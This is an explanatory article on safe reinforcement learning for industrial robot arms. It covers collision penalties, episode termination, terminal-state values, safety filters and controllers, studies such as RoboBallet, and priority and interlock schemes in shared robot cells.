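# Safe reinforcement learning in industrial robot cells: collision avoidance, human-robot interaction and priority schemes

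## What is an industrial robot cell, and what does reinforcement learning do there?

An industrial robot cell is a bounded production area that holds one or more robots with their tools, fixtures and safeguards. Factories build cells for welding, assembly, painting, packing and loading other machines. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot application counts as a cell when safeguards protect the people around it.

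Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers have used it to assign tasks to the robots in a cell, to steer their arms, and to adapt a robot's movements to those of a person working beside it. An error with an industrial arm can crush a person's hand, so researchers have also developed ways to prevent collisions. Some of these methods only discourage collisions, while others rule them out as long as certain assumptions hold.

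### Inside the cell

The most visible part of a cell is its manipulator, a robot arm made of links and motor-driven joints. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists three other components in its technical manual: a controller, a handheld programming unit called a teach pendant, and an end-effector, the gripper, welding torch or other tool at the arm's wrist. Conveyors, machines and fixtures stand around the robot. A fixture clamps a workpiece in a known position, so the robot doesn't need a camera to locate it.

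An arm can usually reach much further than its job requires. OSHA therefore distinguishes the maximum space, which is everything the arm, tool and workpiece could reach by design; the restricted space, which limiting devices enforce; and the operating space, which the program uses. The restricted spaces of neighbouring robots can overlap, so a worker attending to one robot can be struck by the other or trapped between the two.

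The traditional safeguard is a fence. Where people or parts have to pass, sensors replace it: a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening), a laser scanner that sweeps the floor, or a pressure-sensitive mat. The cell in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) has fences, a scanner and a light curtain around a robot that moves parts between the two sides of a U-shaped table. It is designed so that nobody can touch the robot while it is moving. This is difficult because a person keeps walking while the sensor reacts and the arm brakes.

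The safeguards used in open cells have drawbacks. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif point out in *KoARob*, a project on camera-based safety, that light barriers and floor plates halt the robot whenever someone steps in, whether or not that person is in danger. Robots with built-in collision detection avoid those stops, but they react only after hitting something and have to work with limited speed and payload.

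The integrator is the firm that assembles these parts into a working cell. OSHA requires it to complete a documented risk assessment before the cell goes into service. A factory that assembles its own cell takes on the same duties. Two cells with identical equipment need separate assessments, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. Because safety depends on the whole arrangement, ISO (2025), the international standards body, avoids the term "collaborative robot" and refers only to collaborative applications.

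A small handling station, invented for illustration, has a turntable with four fixtures at its center. At the open front, a worker clamps raw castings into the fixture within reach and takes finished ones out. Two robot arms stand behind the table, each with a milling machine beside it. An arm moves a raw casting from the table to its machine and later returns the milled casting to an empty fixture. Either arm can take any casting. Fences close the sides and back, and a laser scanner monitors the floor at the front. Both arms reach over the table, so they can hit each other, the fixtures or the worker's hands.

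A cell similar to this turntable cell has already run in a factory. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an unfenced two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line. A worker loaded motor cores by hand and removed the finished motors, while one arm inserted cables and the other soldered them. In a little over five hours, the robot carried out 324 of these operations, and two failed. The learned controllers came from human demonstrations and camera-guided positioning, not from reinforcement learning, and a conventional program still set the order of the steps.

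### Keeping arms apart without learning

Kim and colleagues note that most factory robots still replay fixed waypoints. An engineer uses the teach pendant to move the arm through the poses at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and stores each one as a waypoint. The arm then repeats the sequence at production speed.

With two arms, the engineer also needs interlocks, which are signals that keep one robot out of a shared zone until another has left it. In the turntable cell, the left arm's program would check that the table is free and mark it as occupied before swinging the arm over it. The right arm would wait at a holding point until the mark clears. *Energy Optimization of Robotic Cells* (2018) applies the same idea to two welding robots that pass parts across a bench, using two timing rules. The second robot may take a part only after the first has put it down, and the first may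 put down another only after the second has left the bench.

Larger stations make this laborious. Spensieri, Carlson and colleagues (2016), in *An Iterative Approach for Collision Free Routing and Scheduling in Multirobot Stations*, describe car-body stations where several robots weld in the same workspace. Planning such a station means assigning welds to robots, choosing how a robot will reach each weld, ordering the welds, finding paths clear of the surroundings, and timing those paths so that the robots don't collide. Engineers did much of this by hand in simulation software. There is a strong incentive to do it well, because a line that cuts its cycle time by a third can build 50% more cars. Lai, Go and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBallet*, estimate that the trajectories alone take hundreds or thousands of hours.

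A major advantage of a hand-made schedule is that the arms repeat the same motion every cycle, so an engineer can inspect it once and know what will happen in later cycles. A learned controller's actions depend on what it observes, so one run without problems is much weaker evidence about the next.

### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning replaces the robot's programmed path with a rule learned in training. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes a learner, called the agent, that interacts with everything else, called the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes state and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number.

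In the turntable cell, the observation might contain the joint angles and speeds of both arms, the angle of the table and a list of the occupied fixtures. The action might be a set of joint speeds for the next tenth of a second. The reward might be 10 when an arm sets a milled casting down in a fixture, and 0 at every other step.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Training repeats the loop many times and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Each run of the task, from a reset to success, failure or a time limit, is called an episode. At the start the agent has no information about which actions lead to reward, so it has to try them, which is the reason *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives for exploration. An exploring arm makes movements that no engineer would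 have programmed, and some of them end in a collision.

What training maximises is the return, a sum over the whole episode in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that discounting keeps the sum from growing without limit in tasks that never end. It also makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a casting delivered after 50 steps, or five seconds, contributes 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, about 6.05. If the arm takes a wider route that needs 70 steps, the same casting contributes about 4.95. Training will therefore favour the short route, even if it passes close to the other arm, unless something else counts against it.

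Exploration is the main reason why most training happens in simulation, where an arm can crash repeatedly without damage. The learner also needs far more attempts than a real cell could supply. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) names this need for data as a major difficulty and rejects direct training on real robots as unsafe, while acknowledging exceptions. *SLAC* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train in a simulator that matches the world as closely as possible and then run the finished policy on the robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. Building such a simulator takes a lot of work, because somebody has to model every object and then tune the physics until the simulated robot behaves like the real one. *SLAC* itself starts with a rough simulator that takes less work to build and then continues training on the physical robot,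 so training on hardware is difficult but possible.

Reliance on simulation limits what the published results can prove. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) grade systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* from level 0, tested only in simulation, to level 5, deployed in a commercial product. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) judged in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that did not consider safety.

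### Three jobs for the learner

"Reinforcement learning in a robot cell" can mean different things, depending on what the action is. Tang and colleagues sort actions by level, from commands for single joints or motors to whole subroutines such as "fetch that part".

At the upper end, the learner chooses which robot does which job. In the turntable cell, it would decide whether the left or the right arm takes the next casting, and a conventional program would carry out the movement. A poor choice wastes time but need not cause a collision, because the lower-level interlocks still work.

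Generating joint motion is riskier because the policy sets the speed of every joint several times a second, there is no written path to inspect, and any bad output goes straight to the motors unless something intercepts it. Some systems learn both to choose tasks and to generate motion. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), mobile robots that tend machines learn which machine to serve and how to drive there without hitting each other. Tang and colleagues point out that when several robots learn in one space, each robot's policy changes during training, so every robot must learn while the others' behaviour keeps changing.

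The remaining job for reinforcement learning is adapting to a person. The policy might learn the worker's rhythm at the turntable and delay a reach until the worker's hands have left the fixture. People are harder to simulate than castings, and a worker may be tired, left-handed or new to the job. A policy that fits the people in its training data very well can still respond wrongly to the next worker and injure them.

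### Four places to put safety

The integrator of the turntable cell could put a safety measure in any of four places to stop the arms from hitting each other or the worker. The four are easy to confuse because a paper may describe any of them as "collision avoidance".

One is the reward, to which the designer adds a collision penalty, a negative reward that is intrinsic in the sense that it is part of the learner's objective. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* applies a large penalty when a collision begins and a smaller one at every step while contact lasts, mainly to discourage the first touch. A learner trained this way will still risk a collision if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. In the example of the two routes above, if a collision on the short route happens at step 25, ends the episode and carries a penalty of 20, the short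 route still has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below about 5 per cent. With a penalty of 200, that threshold drops to about 0.7 per cent, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

Gu and colleagues describe a stricter formulation, in which the learner maximises its return while keeping the expected value of some quantity, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. This is an improvement because it separates safety from productivity. But the limit applies to an average over many episodes, so any single episode can exceed it.

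The simulator can also enforce safety rules during training. Many designers end the episode as soon as the simulator detects a collision, so the learner loses any reward it could still have earned. A simulator can also stop the arm just before contact. Both rules shape what the policy learns, but neither applies once the policy runs on a physical robot. If the simulator stopped the arm during training, the factory cell needs another mechanism to do so.

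An action filter sits between the policy and the motors. Action masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. For example, the policy cannot choose "rotate the table" while the scanner detects someone at the front of the turntable cell. A shield checks the action after the policy chooses it and replaces or alters it if it is unsafe, for instance if a joint speed would carry the left arm into the right. A filter can stay in place on the real robot, unlike a rule that exists only in the simulator, but it depends on an accurate model of the cell. If a casting sticks out further than it does in the model, the shield can let through a motion that causes a collision.

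The last place is a separate safety controller, with its own sensors and logic, which can slow or stop the arm whatever the policy commands. OSHA notes that the safety-related parts of a control system must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest. In cells that people share with robots, such a controller commonly performs one or both of two functions.

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can touch it. In the cells studied in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows down as a person approaches through the warning field and stops when the person enters the protective field.

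Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits. Robots in this mode usually run well below their maximum speed and payload, so that they carry too little energy to injure anyone they touch.

Neither function requires knowledge of how the policy works, which makes a separate controller attractive for a learner that nobody fully understands. Machine learning is also beginning to appear on the safety side, where the consequences of an error depend on how it is used. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where operators stand and to propose a smaller protective field, which a safety engineer then had to review. A camera error could make the proposal wrong but could not switch off the scanner, a condition the two participating companies set before they allowed an installation. In the motor cell of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, a neural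 network interprets the laser measurements that trigger the slowdown and the stop, so if the network misses a person, that monitor does not stop the robot.

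## What does a robot arm learn from a simulated collision?

When two arms collide in a simulator, nothing breaks, so the designer has to decide what happens next. The simulator can subtract reward and let the motion continue, end the episode, or freeze the arm just before contact. This choice can determine whether the arm learns to avoid collisions or to crash as early as possible.

### Continue, reset or freeze

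If the simulator subtracts reward for a collision and continues the episode, the learner experiences both the penalty and what happens afterwards. It may learn to back out of contact, or that contact is worth the penalty. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach targets behind two vertical pillars. The pillars weren't solid, so the gripper could pass straight through one, losing 0.2 reward for every step it spent inside. Every step of the episode also carried a time penalty of 0.05, so the collision penalty for one step equalled the time penalty for four. Hao points out that the ordinary success rate stays near 100 per cent even for a policy that collides in 80 per cent of episodes, and therefore counts a success only if the gripper reaches the target without a collision.

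Ending the episode at a collision stops the arm from continuing through the pillar and keeps useless data out of training. *DeepMimic* (2018), a project on simulated characters that imitate human movement, ends an episode when the character falls and gives no reward for the remaining time. Without this rule, the early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. Similarly, an arm wedged against a fixture would fill the data with near-identical steps.

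But ending the episode at a collision also loses useful data, because the learner never sees what lies beyond the obstacle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, measured the effect on simulated mobile robots driving between obstacles. They set a limit on collisions per episode and reset the scene only when a robot reached it. With a limit of two, the robots reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80 per cent at least 36.7 per cent sooner than with a reset at every collision. Their final success rate in an unfamiliar environment was 80 per cent, compared with 74 per cent.

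A collision budget of 50 did worse than ordinary resets throughout training. Robots that got stuck kept hitting the same obstacle. In a variant that filtered out repeated contacts, a budget of 50 produced 5,587 collisions, of which the filter discarded 94 per cent, while a budget of two produced 231. Wang and colleagues tested only mobile robots, so the best budget for an arm in a crowded cell is unknown.

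Ending an episode at unwanted contact can also make a policy overly conservative. For this reason, *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) drops the usual rule and instead ends episodes when one of the four-legged robots tips over or sinks too low.

A simulator that freezes the arm checks each commanded motion in advance and holds the arm still for that step if the motion would cause a collision. The episode continues, so the policy can still explore the space beyond the obstacle, but it can't pass through the obstacle to get there. Because the training data contains no contact, the policy can't learn to back away after touching a fixture.

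The policy may also learn to rely on the simulator's freeze, which a physical cell would have to replace with its own mechanism. If nothing else in the scene changes, a policy that always gives the same output for the same observation will repeat the blocked command until time runs out.

### When crashing scores better than finishing

Suppose the left arm in the turntable cell has to reach a fixture. To encourage speed, the designer gives a reward of −1 at every step and nothing on arrival. The discount factor is 0.99. If the arm reaches the fixture in 50 steps and the episode ends there, the return is

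G = −(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹) = −(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ −39.5

If the arm hits something at step 3 and the episode ends, the return is

G = −(1 + 0.99 + 0.99²) ≈ −2.97

Crashing scores much better, because it stops the costs. Training will favour a policy that drives the arm into the nearest obstacle. A crash penalty P can reverse this. The penalty arrives at the third step, so discounting shrinks it to 0.99²P, and finishing becomes the better choice when

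2.97 + 0.98P > 39.5, which means P > 37.3

With a penalty of 20 and a step cost of 1, the crash would return −22.6, which is still better than finishing. A penalty of 38 is not enough for every fixture, since one that takes 100 steps to reach raises the threshold to about 62. Early in training, before the arm has found the fixture, the alternative to crashing is to accumulate step costs until the time limit. A penalty above 99 covers every case, because even step costs that continue forever add up to only 100.

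The numbers are very different if a collision doesn't end the episode. When the simulator lets the arm continue through an obstacle, a shortcut that takes 40 steps instead of 50 raises the discounted return by 6.4, so the discounted penalties must total more than 6.4 to deter it. When the simulator freezes the arm instead, the arm can neither take the shortcut nor end the episode early. A blocked step that delays arrival from step 50 to step 51 lowers the return by about 0.6.

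Hao may have run into the same problem. In preliminary runs that ended each episode at a collision, the policy trained without extra safety terms collapsed to a collision rate of 100 per cent. Hao doesn't trace the cause, but the reward penalised the arm for distance and time at every step, so an early crash would have avoided much of that penalty. Hao let the arm pass through the pillars because of this collapse.

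The pattern also appears in much simpler systems. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines the task of balancing a simulated pendulum. When training only minimises costs, ending the episode early creates a false optimum where the controller tips the pendulum out of bounds to avoid further costs. The paper suggests adding a penalty at the final step or an "alive bonus" at every step before it.

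### The value of the final state

Whether the crash pays also depends on a number that designers can easily overlook, which is the value of whatever comes after it. Many learning methods estimate a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. They train the estimate towards a target. *ReBound* (2026), on learning to drive at speed, gives the standard form for episodes that end at a collision:

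y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The flag c is 1 if the step caused a collision and 0 otherwise. When c is 1, the second term disappears and the target is just r, so the learner treats everything after the collision as worth zero.

A value of zero for an end state is low if the other rewards are positive and high if they are negative. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) reports that with negative rewards, the learner keeps returning to end states, even those that represent failure. With positive rewards, it avoids them, which helps if the episode ended in failure but does harm if it ended in success.

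In the turntable example, a designer could assign the final state another value, V, and add no separate penalty. The return for crashing at step 3 is then −2.97 + 0.97V:

| Assumption about what follows the crash | V | Return for crashing |
|---|---|---|
| No further costs | 0 | −2.97 |
| A moderate loss, set by hand | −20 | −22.4 |
| A large loss, set by hand | −50 | −51.5 |
| The step cost continues for ever | −100 | −100 |

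Finishing the task gives a return of −39.5, so it is better than crashing once V is below about −37.6. The last row only removes the false assumption that a crashed arm loses no more time, so it requires no judgement about how bad a collision is.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) turns this idea into a general rule. Once the system enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives −C at every later step. The rule then compares the worst outcome of acting safely with the best outcome of acting unsafely. A safe policy earns at least the minimum reward, r_min, at every step. An unsafe action might earn the maximum, r_max, for up to H steps before the crash, and −C from then on. The safe action scores higher if

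C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

The delay H matters because a collision can become unavoidable some time before a fast-moving arm hits the fixture. With rewards between −1 and 0, the collision penalty C has to exceed 1.11 if the crash comes 10 steps after the action that made it unavoidable, and 1.65 if it comes 50 steps after.

Wang and colleagues mark every collision as terminal when computing the learning target, even if the simulator doesn't reset and the robot continues in the same scene. The action that caused the collision then receives the full penalty, and later success can't offset it. They also delete the first collision-free step after a crash from the training data, so that the learner doesn't treat a position against a wall as a normal starting point.

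### When termination is enough

If the sign of the reward in the turntable example is reversed, the arm gets +1 for every step. A crash at step 3 then returns 2.97, while 50 steps return 39.5, so ending the episode already penalizes the crash. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff, who built a shield for robots that work near people, remark that termination makes a separate collision penalty unnecessary, which is true for rewards like these.

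If every step earns a positive reward, the arm gains by never finishing. Its return approaches 100 if it hovers in free space, so a bonus for arriving at step 50 would have to exceed 99 to make arriving the better choice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency survival bias and the opposite tendency, to end the episode as soon as possible, termination bias.

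*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes both. In each task, the agent can shuttle between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes will do well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, so testing on only one could make a faulty algorithm look good.

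A reward given only for success avoids both biases. In the turntable cell, an arm that receives 10 for each delivered casting and 0 otherwise gains nothing by crashing or hovering. Ending the episode at a collision is enough to make finishing better than crashing, but the arm can still gain from taking risks. If the collision carries no penalty, the shorter of the two delivery routes compared earlier has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below about 18 per cent. With a penalty of 20, that threshold falls to about 5 per cent.

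Real reward functions usually mix several terms, and the balance between them can shift with the length of the task, as can the role of additions such as curiosity rewards for visiting unfamiliar states. Acharya Adde (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning and graph-based approaches for multi-robot collision control*, trained a scheduler for two robots that lay carbon fibre at the German Aerospace Center. At each step the scheduler advances one robot or both along their programmed motions. The reward is +1 for finishing and −1 for a collision, which ends the episode. The penalty is 0.01 for a step in which both robots move, 0.02 for a step in which one waits, and 0.1 for coming close to a collision.

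In an example with 36 steps per robot, moving both robots all the way subtracts 0.36 from the return, so finishing can return 0.64 before discounting. Acharya Adde also presents simulated schedules for actual workpieces, with roughly 1,600 to 2,600 steps per robot. Those steps would subtract at least 18 without discounting, and crashing at once would give a far higher return than finishing. A designer who scales up a task therefore has to recheck the penalty.

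### How large should a penalty be?

Making the penalty for failure very large works in principle. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for systems whose next state is fully determined by the present state and the controller's command. In such systems, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and any larger penalty does too. The proof covers only the states from which a controller can avoid failure forever, called the viability kernel. An arm that hasn't yet touched a fixture but is moving too fast to brake before reaching it is already outside the kernel.

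Chance makes the question harder. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They illustrate the problem with a chain of four states, where the agent can reach its goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. Each step costs 1, so the unsafe state returns −1 and the goal −2, and the agent will prefer the goal only if the unsafe state costs more than 2. For the general case without discounting, they derive a reward for unsafe states of

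R = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected time until the episode ends. C (unrelated to the C above) measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 50 steps and C is 1, the reward for the unsafe state must be below −50. If C is 0.1, it must be below −500.

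C depends on the smallest difference in risk between two policies. An arm can shift its path very slightly and barely change the risk, so C can be close to zero and the required penalty has no upper limit. The two proofs are therefore consistent with the earlier calculation for the two routes, in which no finite penalty ruled out every risk.

Very large penalties also interfere with learning. In a small grid world with a pool of lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training, while smaller ones led to more failures. Their algorithm therefore estimates a suitable penalty during training from the highest and lowest values the learner has found so far. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration, and recommend using the smallest sufficient penalty.

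A well-chosen penalty can speed up learning. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) describes a physical arm with a failsafe that let it try random actions without supervision. When the reward also penalised violations of the safety limits, the arm learned successful policies in about 12,000 steps instead of 20,000, and its training was safer.

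The collision penalty can vary with the arm's position. *gym-gazebo2, a toolkit for reinforcement learning using ROS 2 and Gazebo* (2019) includes a simulated arm that returns to its initial pose after a collision and loses more reward the farther it is from its target. This discourages wild movements far from the goal. At the turntable, however, it would penalize collisions least beside the fixture, where the worker's hands are.

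### A penalty for contact leaves little margin

A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the obstacle, so it is the same for a path that misses a fixture by 1 millimetre as for one that misses it by 5 centimetres. If the closer path is shorter, it scores better overall.

Hao's main experiment shows how much this matters when the cell differs from the simulation. The policies received the gripper's position and speed and the target's position, but no information about the pillars. They could learn roughly where the pillars stood because the layout was the same in every episode, apart from a drift of up to 15 millimetres. Each pillar had a radius of 3 centimetres during training, and Hao then tested the finished policies with radii of up to 5.5 centimetres.

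Policies trained with only the collision penalty cleared the original pillars by 9.6 millimetres on average and reached the target safely in 92.5 per cent of episodes. That figure dropped to 32.9 per cent when the pillars had a radius of 4 centimetres, and to 9.5 per cent at 5.5 centimetres. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 made almost no difference. Raising it to 10 reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent, but only 2 of 10 training runs produced a policy that was safe in at least half of the episodes with the largest pillars.

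Charging the arm for coming close worked much better. Hao added a cost that begins 8 centimetres from the pillar and rises towards its surface:

Φ = ((0.08 − d) / 0.08)²

where d is the distance from the surface in metres. With the weight of 1.5 that Hao used, a step costs about 0.38 at a distance of 4 centimetres and 1.5 at the surface. The average clearance grew to 47.9 millimetres, and the arm still reached the target safely in 89.4 per cent of episodes with the largest pillars. The price was a path about 19 per cent longer.

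For the turntable cell, this suggests penalising closeness as well as contact, since a casting that sticks out further than its model is much like a thicker pillar. But the policy keeps the fixed distance it learned, so a larger obstacle leaves less clearance. Hao's simulation also registers a collision only when the gripper enters a pillar, so the forearm could sweep through one without a penalty.

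### Two arms and sixteen pins

In *AI in Collaborative Robotics*, Nicksch, Leyendecker and colleagues (2021) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Technology, RWTH Aachen University and a Beijing research institute applied a collision penalty to a station much like the turntable cell. They simulated two six-jointed KUKA arms that move 16 cylindrical pins from a pallet to a turntable. A conventional program, called the manager, assigns the subtasks. A separate learned policy for each arm then chooses where the gripper should go next, and an ordinary controller calculates the joint movements.

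The reward favours short distances to the target and short completion times. Because this alone would make the arms fast but likely to hit each other or nearby equipment, Nicksch and colleagues added a penalty triggered by the simulator's collision detector. They trained both arms together for about 12 hours, or 1,000 episodes. At first the reward was low and had sharp peaks, which they attribute to frequent collisions. Later it approached its maximum of zero. Some peaks remained because the policies were still exploring, and they switched exploration off for the final tests.

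In those tests the two arms palletised all 16 pins in 86.14 seconds without colliding. This was 46 per cent less time than a single hand-taught robot needed, which implies about 160 seconds for the single robot. One robot is a weak baseline for two, since two hand-taught robots splitting the work perfectly would take about 80 seconds, slightly less than the learned pair. A fairer comparison would be with two hand-taught arms using interlocks. Waiting at the interlocks might well push their time above 86 seconds, but the study did not test this.

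The study's safety evidence is also limited. Nicksch and colleagues tested only in simulation and report neither the size of the penalty nor the number of test runs. They list the positions of an arm's own gripper and the target among each policy's observations, but not the position of the other arm. If the list is complete, the arms avoided each other by learning compatible routines, which could fail if one arm started late. The study does show that a penalty can lead to collision-free motion on a fixed task, with much less manual path planning.

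### RoboBallet

RoboBallet handles a much larger problem and combines a penalty with freezing. Google DeepMind, University College London and Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, developed it to replace manual programming. Intrinsic estimates that programming the world's 4.3 million industrial robots takes more than 100 million hours, according to The Decoder's *RoboBallet uses AI to choreograph multiple industrial robots*. Lai and colleagues trained RoboBallet to control up to eight seven-jointed arms that share up to 40 tasks. Each task is a position and orientation for a gripper to reach, and any arm may do any task in any order. The policy chooses up to 56 joint speeds every tenth of a second, which assigns the tasks, orders them and plans the motion together.

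An ordinary neural network for this job would have to grow with every extra arm or obstacle. RoboBallet uses a graph neural network, which represents each arm, task and obstacle in the cell as a node, with connections between nodes. An arm's node holds its joint angles and speeds, a task's node records whether the task is done, and the connections carry relative positions. At each step, the network processes every connection with the same learned function, adds up the results that arrive at each arm, and converts them into joint speeds. What it learns about one arm and one obstacle therefore applies to all of them. The computation still grows with the square of the number of arms, because every arm is connected to every other.

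The learning algorithm is Twin-Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3). Two networks, called critics, estimate the return that will follow an action, and training adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Random movements rarely complete a task, so Lai and colleagues also train on altered copies of unsuccessful episodes. In each copy, some of the targets are moved onto the paths that the arms happened to take, and the copy is treated as a success. Training covered about a million randomly generated cells, each with 30 box-shaped obstacles.

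The reward at each step has two parts:

R = (change in the fraction of tasks solved) + C_col × (number of robots that would collide)

The published settings list C_col as 15, which must be subtracted from the reward to act as the penalty that Lai and colleagues describe. Solving all the tasks in an episode earns 1, so with 40 tasks each one earns 0.025. Taken at face value, the penalty for a single attempted collision equals the reward for 600 tasks.

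The formula counts robots that would collide because the simulator prevents actual collisions. If the commanded speeds would bring an arm into contact with itself, another arm or an obstacle, the simulator sets that arm's speeds to zero for the step. Lai and colleagues note that in theory this makes the penalty unnecessary, since a blocked arm loses time and discounting lowers the value of delayed rewards. With their discount factor of 0.94, a delay of one step reduces the value of all later rewards by 6 per cent. In practice, the explicit penalty led to fewer attempted collisions and faster plans.

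Even a penalty of this size didn't stop the attempts quickly. The policy took 6 to 24 hours of training to solve 95 per cent of the tasks, and the number of collisions kept falling for another two to six days.

For eight arms and 40 tasks, RoboBallet plans a tenth of a second of motion in about 0.3 milliseconds on one high-end graphics processor, over 300 times faster than real time. On a single processor core, it still plans three times faster than real time. This speed makes it practical to test many cell layouts, and better arm placement cut execution times by up to 33 per cent.

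No published method could handle the full problem, so Lai and colleagues tested the quality of RoboBallet's plans on a smaller one with four arms and 20 tasks. Each arm had five tasks that no other arm could reach. The baseline used RRT-Connect, a standard planner that grows branching paths from the start and the goal until they meet. It tried every order of tasks and up to a fixed number of arm postures for each task. RoboBallet's plans were about as short as the baseline's when the baseline could try up to eight postures per task. The baseline's job was easier because it planned each arm as if the others weren't there, but it had to reach each target exactly, while RoboBallet could stop within 2.5 centimetres and 15 degrees.

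Adding arms also cut the average execution time for sets of 20 tasks, from about 7.5 seconds with four arms to 4.5 seconds with eight. This is a reduction of 40 per cent, not 60 per cent as Lai and colleagues report, because the new time is 60 per cent of the old one. Their conclusion that the scaling is close to ideal still holds, since the number of tasks for the busiest arms also falls to 60 per cent, from five to three.

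Finally, the researchers ran plans on four physical Franka Panda arms. For these runs, they trained the policy to keep a collision margin of 1 centimetre and smoothed its output into curves with 1,000 positions per second, since the policy produces only ten. The demonstration shows that real arms can follow such plans, but it doesn't measure how often a plan would fail in production. It also covers only reaching. Lai and colleagues leave picking up parts, which changes the shape of what the arm is carrying, to future work.

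### Does it matter that a penalty guarantees nothing?

The proofs about penalties concern optimal policies, and training doesn't produce one. Massiani and colleagues explicitly set aside approximation errors and the question of how to learn safely. A real network is trained on a limited number of situations and interpolates between them, so it can choose a bad action in a cell that looks slightly different, however heavily that action would have been penalized in training. The penalty also shapes the network's weights only during training, so it can't stop an arm that is about to hit a fixture in the factory.

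A defender of RoboBallet could argue that these problems matter little if someone checks the path before the arms move, as Lai and colleagues suggest. The policy runs step by step in the simulator, which records the resulting path. An engineer can inspect the recording and process it further before sending it to the robots, which then replay a fixed path, as they would after manual programming. A collision checker can examine that path without any information about the network that produced it. If it finds a problem, the engineer can discard the plan and generate another from a different arrangement.

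This is a strong reply for a fenced cell with known parts, because safety between the arms then depends on the check, and a badly trained policy wastes time by producing plans that fail it. But the check has to cover the motion the arms will carry out. A gripper travelling at 1 metre per second moves 10 centimetres between two of RoboBallet's steps, so a checker that tests only the end points can miss a collision with a thin strut. Smoothing changes the path again, so the check has to be run on the final path. The geometry also has to be accurate, since a casting that sticks out 2 centimetres further than its model uses up a 1-centimetre margin.

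A path also includes timing. Two arms that cross the same space a second apart are safe only while both keep to schedule. If a fault stops one, the other has to stop too or follow a new plan that someone has checked.

Inspecting a path in advance doesn't work when the policy has to react to something during the run. Lai and colleagues expect their planner to be fast enough to replan as conditions change, but they note that replanning would also require reliable perception and arms that track their paths accurately without post-processing. An arm that adjusts to a worker's hands produces its path as it moves, so any check has to run during the movement.

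## Who goes first when robots share a station?

Two robot arms can't collide in a shared space if only one may enter at a time. Factories used this principle long before anyone applied machine learning to robot cells, and it is much simpler than checking every movement. A priority rule decides which arm goes first, but a separate mechanism is needed to make the other arm wait.

### Ordering the work and keeping arms apart

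A fixed priority rule always favours the same robot. In the turntable cell, the left arm might go first whenever both arms need the table, because its milling machine is slower. Under first in, first out (FIFO), the arm that requested the table first goes first. Neither rule stops an arm, so if a fault keeps the left arm over the table, the right arm will hit the left arm unless something checks that the table is free.

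Zone interlocks make that check, because an arm has to claim a zone before entering it. The zones have to cover all the space that both arms, and anything they carry, can reach. The interlocks don't protect the worker at the front of the table, because people don't claim zones.

Planning the robots one after another lets them work closer together. The planner finds a path for the left arm as if the right arm weren't there. It then treats that path, with its timing, as a moving obstacle and plans the right arm around it. If the left arm sweeps over the middle of the table between seconds one and three, the right arm can take another route or arrive later. The order can determine whether both arms get a path. If the left arm's path ends above the fixture that the right arm needs, the right arm may have no path, even though planning the right arm first would have worked.

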